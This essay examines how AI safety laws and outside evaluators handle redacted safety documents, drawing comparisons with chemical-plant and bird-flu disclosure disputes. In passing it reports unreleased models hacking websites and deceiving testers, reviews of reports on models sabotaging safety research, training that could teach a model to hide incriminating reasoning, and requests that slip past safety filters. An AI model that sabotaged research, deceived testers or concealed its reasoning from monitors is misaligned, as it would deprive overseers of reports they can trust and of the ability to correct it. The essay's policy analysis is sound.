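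An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public. The committee's analysis lists the removal of this provision among several changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

California's constitution requires the legislature to explain any new limit on access to public records. The legislature said it exempted these reports because they may contain information that could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident, and it didn't mention trade secrets. That is a good reason to withhold some passages, but the exemption covers every report in full, including one that contains nothing dangerous.

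Developers have a smaller complaint, noted by Martinez, that the permission to redact covers only published documents and does not let them black out a supplier's secrets in a report to the state. The risk seems modest, since the developer sends only a summary or a short statement, and the Office must restrict internal-use reports to staff who need to know. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets.

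From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report on incidents, with details anonymised and combined and trade secrets left out. Few companies train models of this size, so the Office may find it difficult to say much about an incident without identifying the developer.

Employees may be a better check. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical incident risk if they tell the Attorney General that their employer has broken the law, and it bars contracts that forbid such reports. An employee who had seen the redacted and unredacted versions of the framework could report that the company blacked out the failure rate for no good reason.

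### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment replaced the original text, and its redaction clause, as given in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is almost identical to California's.

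Hattingh reported that the 2025 bill let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division ask for the unredacted framework. The amended law dropped this safeguard, but it creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that may add publication requirements and make developers send it their frameworks. The office could presumably use that power to ask for unredacted copies.

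Illinois kept the audit requirement that California dropped. Under SB 315, enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must publish frameworks from 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see the unredacted version of everything the developer has published, although the developer can require the auditor to read it on the premises without taking notes. Since the auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including the redaction rule, it should notice a redaction that protects nothing. The developer pays the auditor but may not make payment depend on the result.

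The auditor's report is also redacted. The developer publishes the redacted copy within 30 days and sends it to the state, and officials who request access also receive a redacted version. The law exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests, but does not require developers to provide one. In Illinois, a private firm chosen by the developer can therefore read more than the Attorney General can.

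The European Union does the reverse. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports. They publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards.

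Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci argues that it protects companies too well, because officials may request only data that are "strictly necessary" and a company can delay them merely by asserting secrecy. He would give companies 30 days to substantiate a claim, after which the regulator would see the material in a secure setting. His worry applies less to developers that have signed the Code, since they have already agreed to hand over the full documents. Article 78 doesn't excuse any developer from publishing, as Margoni and King argued about training data.

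| Rules | What a developer may withhold from the public | Who sees the full text | Who can contest a redaction | Public-interest override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets; details that threaten its cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | Nobody outside the company, unless the state investigates | The Attorney General, by suing for a penalty | None |
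| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same, unless the new office requires more | The same | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The auditor | The auditor can report a breach, but only the Attorney General can sue | None |
| EU, Code of Practice | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards | The AI Office | No set procedure | None in the Code, but one applies to requests for documents |

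The last entry could be important because the AI Office, like the EMA, has to answer public requests for documents, and it cannot withhold them to protect commercial interests if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It is unclear how the courts would apply that test to a safety framework, but people can at least request one. In the three American states, developers do not have to give the government their unredacted frameworks, so the government may have no unredacted copy for anyone to request.

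The table also simplifies the Attorney General's role. None of the state laws mentions a challenge to a redaction. Each allows a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a "compliant document", and a framework with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. (New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations.) Suppose the Attorney General wins a case over one in ten unnecessary redactions, a rate that is invented and probably too high. At the first-violation maximum, each unnecessary redaction would then cost the developer $100,000 on average, plus legal fees, so the developer would have little reason to publish anything whose secrecy is worth more than that.

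### An override and a way to contest redactions

Hattingh saw two problems in the 2025 bills and proposed a remedy for each. Both problems remain in the enacted laws. Developers can redact information that is not really a trade secret, because nobody checks the claim. They can also lawfully redact a genuine trade secret that the public needs to understand the danger.

He suggested a public-interest override for genuine trade secrets. A developer could not redact information as a trade secret if the public needed it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks from a model or about how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact information for security reasons. Legislators could add specific rules where they already know what should be secret or disclosed, for example that model weights stay secret and that descriptions of testing techniques must be detailed enough for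 readers to judge the techniques.

The override would probably force developers to disclose fewer secrets than they fear. In the example above, the developer could publish the results of its pathogen test, say how many attempts the model had, and have an outside expert confirm that the test measures what it should. The public would then be reasonably well informed without learning how the test works. If no such alternative existed, the developer would have to publish the method. For the failure rate, the override would mainly spare the Attorney General from having to prove that it wasn't a trade secret, since the developer would have to publish it either way.

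To deal with false claims, Hattingh would have developers send every redaction, with a justification, to the Attorney General, who would decide whether it meets the legal standard. Before challenging a redaction, the office would hear from the developer and let it suggest another way to inform the public. The developer would then publish the revised framework. A legislature could require these reviews, make them optional, or assign them to an independent body. Hattingh compares the proposal to the reviews and public petitions in federal chemical law.

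That comparison is not entirely encouraging, since hardly anyone has filed a petition. But frontier AI would produce far fewer claims than chemicals do. If ten developers each published five documents a year with ten redactions apiece (invented figures again), the Attorney General would have 500 redactions to review, which even the EPA's slow TSCA programme could finish in just over six months. Finding staff who understand the redacted passages would be harder.

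Hattingh thought the override more important than the procedure because it would also establish what developers can expect. A company that was told from the start that it may have to publish safety-critical secrets has a weaker claim later that the state has taken its property. xAI has already challenged another California law, on training data (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*).

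Neither remedy would make everything public. The override applies to redactions, so it would not reveal a failure rate that the developer left out of the draft. It also would not release the assessments of internal use, which developers send only to the state. To make that information public, a legislature would need to require developers to publish it.

### The case against an override

Keller and Aplin expect exceptions such as an override to be uncertain, too broad and ineffective. Chemical regulation has shown each of these faults. The European rule on emissions led to years of litigation, and one court read it too broadly. In the United States, companies claimed confidentiality for many health studies despite TSCA's rule on them.

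Those examples also show that exceptions can work, since the emissions rule did eventually open the glyphosate toxicity studies to the public. But the uncertainty is real, and Hattingh's wording would add to it, because people can legitimately disagree about when the public is "reasonably" informed. Listing some categories in advance, as he suggests, would help.

The Illinois auditor is the closest the state laws come to the third-party stewards that Keller and Aplin prefer, but it is an imperfect steward because the developer selects and pays it. Even a perfect steward would need a rule to apply. Suppose the auditor agrees that the pathogen test is a trade secret but thinks readers can't judge the model's safety without it. The auditor would have to accept the redaction because Illinois law allows it, but could object under Hattingh's override. Third-party stewards and the override therefore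 work better together.

Developers have their own reasons to prefer a fixed rule. Because the clauses in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical, a company can prepare one framework and know roughly what it may redact. A secret that must be disclosed in one state is lost everywhere, including Europe and China, so if Illinois alone adopted an override, its officials would in effect decide for everyone. A developer also needs to know the rule before it pays for a new test or signs a confidentiality agreement with a supplier.

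This is a good argument for having the same rule in every state, listing categories in advance and letting a developer obtain a decision before it publishes. It supports the present rule less well, because that rule is predictable mainly in that the developer decides for itself what to redact, and a clear duty to publish failure rates would be just as predictable.

An override might also lead developers to write vaguer frameworks. They could do this more easily than drug companies can with clinical reports, because no regulator has to approve a framework. The best answer is for the law to specify more of what a framework must contain. New York has gone slightly further than California here by asking developers to describe their practices "in detail".

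### The first year

Only California's rules on frameworks and model reports were in force during 2026, and they produced little public evidence about redactions. SB 53 does not require anyone to count them. The annual reports due from 2027 will cover incidents and employees' complaints, but not how often developers claimed trade secrecy or whether those claims were justified. The EMA has counted the commercial redactions it accepted, down to the page. A researcher could count the visible redactions in published frameworks, but that would miss anything developers had already left out.

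It is also hard to tell whether SB 53 is being enforced. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), a guide for companies published in July, explains the penalties but mentions no case in which the Attorney General had sought one. A compliance guide is weak evidence about enforcement, and the law was then only six months old.

Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, refers to several of the year's incidents, in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in testing. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more narrowly than many people would. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if the model uses it to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore have no duty to report a model that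 broke into a website but hurt nobody. Even if the developer did report the incident, the public couldn't request the report.

Federal officials used older powers instead. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that an agency can issue before it decides whether to sue. Curi, citing a person familiar with the investigation, reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to make senior executives testify.

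By comparing a company's marketing with its internal records, the FTC can check whether the company told customers that its models were safer than its own staff believed. This may uncover facts that a safety framework left out. But the FTC polices unfair or deceptive conduct, so it would have less basis for acting against a company that made no claims about safety. Its inquiry also covers incidents that have already happened, whereas a framework is supposed to inform people before a model is released.

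The EU's AI Office also demanded unpublished safety records in October. Neither demand makes the records public. Article 78 requires the AI Office to protect commercial secrets, and federal law generally exempts what the FTC collects in this way from freedom of information requests. The public is most likely to see the American documents if the FTC sues and they become evidence in court.

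## Secrecy claimed for public safety rather than profit

State AI laws let developers redact passages to protect public safety and security as well as trade secrets. Withholding information for safety or security requires a different argument from withholding it for profit. When Solvay withheld a chemical's name for commercial reasons, the neighbours stood to gain from publication and the company stood to lose. When a company withholds a fact because an attacker could use it, the neighbours may need that fact to protect themselves, but an attacker could also use it to hurt them.

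A public-interest override like Hattingh's therefore can't settle such a case just by asking whether the public needs the information. The company's wishes also count for less, because although it may disclose its trade secrets whenever it likes, it has no right to endanger its neighbours by doing so.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the usual term for this kind of danger, "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk from spreading "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition covers the risk that a leaked recipe will erase a company's lead, which Bostrom calls an intellectual property hazard. He uses "enemy hazard" for information that makes an enemy more dangerous. A company can therefore call a passage an information hazard without saying whether it fears rivals or attackers.

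Bostrom also distinguishes hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, and sometimes merely from proof that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing to facts that are already public, which saves an adversary the trouble of searching for them.

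Redaction works best on data. It can't withdraw an idea that is already public, and a clumsy attempt may make matters worse, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom set out only to catalogue the harms that information can cause, without estimating how common they are or weighing them against the benefits of openness, so calling something an "information hazard" is not in itself a reason to withhold it.

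### Worst-case scenarios for chemical plants

The United States has argued for more than 25 years about whether to keep information about chemical accident risks secret for public safety. Under the Clean Air Act, plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must file a risk management plan with the EPA. Part of the plan describes a worst-case accident, including how far the chemical could travel and how many people live within that distance. The original rules made the plans public, and officials worried that terrorists would read them online.

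The U.S. *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) temporarily kept the scenarios off the internet and required the president to assess how much online publication would increase the risk of terrorism and how much it would encourage plants to prevent accidents. The two assessments came out in April 2000. The Justice Department found that in almost half of the worst-case scenarios for toxic chemicals, more than 1,000 people lived within reach, and that a collection of such facts would help criminals choose targets. The EPA found that publication would probably make accidents fewer and less severe.

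The government settled on reading rooms, where visitors may not photocopy or remove the documents. PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules* counts 55 of these rooms and says each visitor may see the scenarios for ten plants a month. (The EPA's latest proposal gives the limit as ten a year.) Visitors may also see the scenarios for every plant that threatens the area where they live or work. At ten a month, one person would need 96 years to read about all 11,510 plants registered in 2023. The limit makes it hard to compile a national list of targets, but it does little to stop someone who already has one plant in mind.

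Congress seems to have feared the national list most. It barred officials from releasing rankings of plants and made them liable to fines, but not imprisonment, for disclosing the scenarios. A company was still free to publish its own scenario, and most plants had to hold a public meeting about theirs and certify to the FBI that they had done so. Residents can also enter an address on an EPA website to learn whether it lies within any plant's danger zone, without seeing the full scenario.

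After the attacks of September 2001, the EPA took companies' risk management plans off its website, including parts that Congress had left open to the public. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to change the rules again, describes several later reversals. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026) lists the companies' compliance deadlines.

| Date | What the EPA did |
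|---|---|
| January 2017 | Required companies to give hazard information within 45 days to anyone who asked |
| December 2019 | Cancelled this duty before it took effect, because the 2017 rule had given too little weight to security |
| March 2024 | Restored the duty from May 2027, but only for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles; also put most of the plans, without the scenarios, in a searchable online tool |
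| April 2025 | Took the tool offline, after industry groups had requested this in January |
| February 2026 | Proposed to restore the tool without its map, limit searches to county or plant name, and cancel companies' duty to answer requests |

The 2026 notice also includes a request for comments on closing the tool permanently. A 2026 regulatory agenda from OMB, the White House budget office, lists the rule at the proposal stage.

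### Neighbours, firefighters and security officials

The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, told the EPA that too much transparency can help terrorists and hostile states decide which infrastructure to attack. The Justice Department made the same argument in 2000. The argument can hold even if every fact is already public somewhere, because collecting the facts in one place creates an attention hazard by pointing attackers to them.

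Chernila and Pacenza (2026) take the neighbours' side in *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, a comment for an environmental data group. They argue that a release can't be both catastrophic enough to attract terrorists and too minor for residents to need to know about it. This is a good reply to the EPA, which cites the danger of an attack while proposing to relax safety rules at the same plants. It is less effective against a security official who accepts that residents need the information but thinks publishing it would hurt them more than withholding it.

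Firefighters need to know what is in a plant before they enter it. The EPA said in 2019 that first responders would keep their access, and the law lets state and local officials see the scenarios. In practice, responders' access depends largely on local emergency planning committees. A 2023 survey found 2,554 active committees and 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status, so about a third may not be passing anything on. Chernila and Pacenza say that residents and responders had no access to the plant's plan when there was an explosion at the Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in March 2026. They don't say what anyone would have done differently with the plan.

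There is little evidence of misuse. The EPA cites a 2021 database by Iaiani and colleagues, who found 84 intentional acts against chemical and petrochemical sites but, excluding transport and pipelines, no terrorist attack on the process industries in North America since the 1970s. The agency also knows of no new data linking public access to crime. However, the scenarios have been in reading rooms for most of the internet era, so this record can't show what would happen if the EPA published them online.

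It is also too short to rule out rare attacks. If attacks occur at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in the 41 years from 1980 to 2020 is

e^(−41λ),

which is still 5% when λ is 0.073, or about one attack every 14 years.

A much smaller change in the rate could decide whether publication is worthwhile. The EPA puts the measurable cost of accidents at one group of refineries and chemical makers at about $278 million a year. Suppose that publication would prevent 1% of this cost and that a successful attack would cost $10 billion (both figures are invented). Publication would then be worthwhile only if it raised the yearly chance of an attack by less than

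$2.78 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.00028,

or about one in 3,600. Nobody could detect such a small change in a few decades of data.

Since the evidence can't settle the matter, it makes sense to look for rules that help neighbours without helping attackers much. The six-mile limit is a reasonable attempt. According to Primatech, a safety consultancy, the EPA chose it because 90% of worst-case distances for toxic chemicals are six miles or less, and because the limit makes a nationwide collection harder to assemble. It still excludes some people who live farther away but within reach of the largest releases. The 2026 proposal to remove the map strikes a worse balance, because a patient attacker could still search county by county, while a resident near a county line could easily miss a plant on the other side.

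### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two teams funded by NIH, the American government's medical research agency, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. They submitted their papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*.

That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, recommended withholding key details. The board feared that somebody could use the data to create and release a highly dangerous virus, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) adds that the board expected more laboratories to start working on the viruses, which would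 make an accidental release more likely. The advice was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and the journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

The details could also help defend against bird flu, since scientists who monitor it could look for similar changes in wild strains. CTV News reports that no system existed for giving the details only to people who needed them, and that American export-control law would have made it impossible to share the data if the journals had published redacted papers. In practice, this meant the details would either be published in full or reach almost nobody. The World Health Organization advised full publication in February 2012.

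The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts and new information. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further review and revision. NIH (2012) explained that the revised papers would help flu surveillance and did not appear to enable direct misuse. The health secretary and the director of NIH accepted the advice in April, and both papers had appeared by the end of June.

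The original worry may have been reasonable despite the reversal. A third of the board still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, and one member told reporters that the board would have preferred to stick with redaction. But redaction could have protected only the data, because the world had known for months that such a virus was possible, and the dispute had made the papers famous.

The procedure had two strengths that most AI redactions lack. Independent experts read the full text before advising on it. The scientists also wanted to publish, so nobody could suspect them of using biosecurity as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

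### Stating an AI risk without giving the means

AI developers can usually say that a danger exists, and how large it is, without explaining how to cause harm. Suppose that people with no training in biology score 10% on a test of hazardous knowledge when they use a search engine, and 30% when they use a new model (invented figures). Publishing both scores, with a description of who took the test and whether the model's safeguards were on, would show the public that the model makes a substantial difference without revealing the answers.

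| Case | What the public can learn | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | Whether an address is in a danger zone | A national ranking of plants by the number of people in reach |
| Biological test of a model | How much the model improved people's scores | The questions, the answers and the model's advice |
| Cyber test of a model | How many break-in exercises it completed, and in how many attempts | Working attacks and details of unrepaired flaws |
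| Safeguard test | How often dangerous requests get through | The requests that got through |

A developer might object that even a score is an attention hazard, because attackers could use it to choose a model. This objection has some force if the score is broken down finely enough to show exactly where the model helps most, but it is weak for an overall score. Nearly all the companies in the Transparency Index already advertise what their models can do, and an attacker can compare released models by trying them. Legislators and hospitals can't run such tests so easily, and they need the result to decide how much protection to demand.

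Some facts are dangerous to publish only for a while. A developer that finds a simple way around its own safeguards can reasonably fix the weakness before describing it, much as researchers give a software company time to fix a flaw before disclosing it.

As with bird flu, defenders sometimes need to know how the harm could be caused as well as how large the risk is. Other developers could use the requests that got past one company's filter to fix their own filters. A company worried only about attackers should be willing to share those requests in confidence with trustworthy rivals. If it refuses, it is probably protecting a commercial advantage too.

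### Redactions that give two reasons

A developer may want to withhold the same passage to protect both a trade secret and public safety, and California's law lets it cite both reasons. Suppose it blacks out a page about its pathogen test and writes "trade secret; public safety" in the margin. The page describes a clever method of marking answers, which is a commercial secret, and lists dangerous questions, which are a security risk. It also gives the final score, which neither reason justifies withholding.

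The combined label makes the redaction hard to challenge. An official who shows that the marking method is well known in the industry has answered only the commercial claim, and must then find a biologist to assess the security claim. If each claim had an even chance of surviving a challenge, and the two were independent, the chance that at least one would survive is

1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

It would also weaken Hattingh's proposed override, which applies to trade secrets but not to security redactions. A developer could avoid the override by adding the words "public safety" to every commercial redaction.

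OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it left details out of its GPT-4 report. It is much easier to see how a rival could use the model's size than how an attacker could. If OpenAI had given a reason for each omission, readers could have asked what danger it had in mind when it cited safety.

The chemical-plant dispute shows that reasons for secrecy are much easier to assess separately. Companies objected to the 2024 disclosure rule because of its cost and the security risk. The EPA estimated the cost at $12.8 million a year, which Chernila and Pacenza divided by the number of plants to get $1,112 per plant. That figure largely answers a large refinery's complaint about cost, but it is irrelevant to the risk of terrorism. The security complaint needs its own evidence, and the EPA admits that it has little.

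A rule for AI could require developers to label each redacted passage to show whether they are withholding it from rivals or from attackers. For a commercial claim, the developer would explain what a rival could do with the passage. For a security claim, it would name the general kind of attack and explain why a less detailed version would not be safe to publish. On the page about the pathogen test, the developer would have to redact the method and the questions under different labels, and it could not redact the score because neither label would apply.

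Labeling commercial and security claims separately would also make inconsistencies easier to see. If a developer said a test result was too dangerous to publish but showed it to prospective customers, an official could ask why. If the developer dropped a commercial claim once its rivals had caught up, it could not then keep the passage secret for security reasons it had never mentioned.

The obvious way to defeat such a rule is to label everything a security risk, since outsiders are reluctant to demand the release of something that might help a terrorist. Someone who understands the danger and can read the withheld passage would therefore need to check the labels, as the NSABB did with the bird-flu papers. California and New York don't routinely provide such a reviewer. The Illinois auditor will be able to see the full text from 2028, but may need to hire a biologist to judge it.

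## Confidential access for outside evaluators

Until the Illinois auditors start work, the outsiders most likely to have read a developer's redacted passages are evaluators the developer has invited. They promise confidentiality, much as a doctor does when she requests a secret chemical name under EPCRA. The law requires the chemical company to answer the doctor, but an AI developer can generally refuse an evaluator, so it has more bargaining power when they negotiate terms.

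### How METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic drafted a report on whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, for example by secretly spoiling safety research. Anthropic argued that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low, and asked METR to review both the argument and the planned redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process.

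On 20 August Anthropic gave a small team at METR the complete draft, the proposed redactions and the replacement text. The two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, and at first the team could not share the draft with most of its colleagues. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a joint chat channel. Anthropic also showed the team an internal review of the draft, sample data from earlier tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's abilities.

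METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, similar to the one it had used to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, in case those answers were misleading. Anthropic advertised for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, so the interviews were a weak check on the company's answers.

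METR's written questions achieved more. They led Anthropic to find a mistake that a reader of the published report could hardly have caught. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

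Anthropic's redactions covered how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. The company marked each redaction in the text. METR agreed with Anthropic that the passages were either commercially sensitive or open to misuse, and judged the redactions justified on balance. It thought publishing the passages would have done little for transparency or safety and might have done harm.

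METR accepted that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, relying on Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective compute had gone into it. Effective compute is the amount of calculation adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic redacted the estimate, and METR asked it to summarise what it had removed. Readers of the published report can now learn that METR saw such an estimate, but not what the number was. METR thought this was appropriate, although it could not verify the estimate and the public therefore has to rely on an evaluator that had to trust the company.

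The nondisclosure agreement also required METR to send its own review to Anthropic before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR says in a footnote that they had informally agreed that Anthropic would check for leaks, not approve conclusions. Anthropic kept to that agreement, but METR would have had little to rely on if its review had been more hostile and Anthropic had taken a broader view of what counts as a leak. METR also could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so readers can see the questions but can't tell which answers were reassuring.

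### Agreement despite weak evidence

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, after reading the unredacted version. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it found several of the supporting claims weak, and said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

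METR's next review, in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, relying partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its results poor evidence of the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

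The headline "METR agrees with Anthropic" would have been true in both cases but would have omitted most of METR's findings. An evaluator's right to publish its conclusion is therefore much less valuable without the right to publish its reasons. These reviews also show that an evaluator bound to secrecy can severely criticise its host in public, at least when the host tolerates it.

A draft of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones in Anthropic's report. Anthropic fixed many of them, METR found some new ones, and the published review listed 3 significant problems and 9 minor ones. The revisions presumably improved Anthropic's report, but they also hid how weak the first draft had been. For the two later reports, in 2026, METR published reviews of both the original and revised versions, and recommended that people read the review of the original.

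METR has also tried reviewing several companies together. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report itself. According to METR's announcement, which Backlist reposted as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies "had no editorial control".

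No company could rewrite METR's sentences, but a company that decides which evidence METR may cite can still make a conclusion less convincing. Another advantage of the arrangement is that METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for a company to release a model, so it can cover models that companies are using internally and the public has not heard of.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to control

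On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same kind of access, and days later his company said assessors should have "editorial independence". Late that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation but no instructions for carrying it out.

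Both companies were less generous in private negotiations, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published on 13 October. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October the companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff might carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

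Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports, and that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

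These answers contradict the unnamed sources less than they seem to. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company with that clause does not need to approve the whole text, because it can remove any passage it calls confidential. How much control this gives the company depends on whether anyone can dispute the label.

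The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR works with several competing developers, and on 31 August it disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But editorial control over public reports would not stop someone from stealing a secret or an evaluator from selling one to a rival. Preventing theft requires measures such as company-owned laptops and separation between an evaluator's teams. To prevent accidental disclosure in a report, a company needs only the power to remove the secret itself.

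Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once addresses the fear that they will pass secrets from one to the other, but it makes evaluators harder to find, because few people have the skills for this work. If the ban covered whole organisations, it could also rule out a report like METR's on four developers.

Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in September, in a public letter. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The letter asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

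### The terms the companies published

Talks with Anthropic had begun to shift by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The six team members have company hardware, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified, provided it does not reveal what was deleted.

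The team has no access to customers' data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share it when it really matters. The team works separately from METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

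A model's architecture matters for risk mainly if it makes the model's reasoning unreadable. METR showed one way to handle this in its 2025 checklist, where it asked Anthropic to confirm that the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible word and the next. An evaluator can ask this without seeing the design, and a rival would learn little from the answer, but only the company can check whether the answer is true.

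Only METR has these terms so far. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. The middle tier carries publication rights similar to METR's but less access. In the lowest tier, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. Anthropic may reasonably want to know an evaluator before trusting it, but the public might most want an uncensored opinion from an evaluator Anthropic does not yet know.

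OpenAI's arrangements have varied more. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The evaluators said they expected more transparency next time.

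On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's public terms are the most detailed, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them. Under these terms, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even if it is evidence for one of Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

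| Arrangement | What the company may do to the evaluator's text | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review for Anthropic, October 2025 | Review it before publication, by informal understanding only for leaks | That the review took place and changed nothing; it could also comment on redactions in Anthropic's own report |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Redact sensitive information from a summary | Nothing independently about particular redactions |
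| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Require deletions in predefined categories | Whether each deletion was justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI, since November 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

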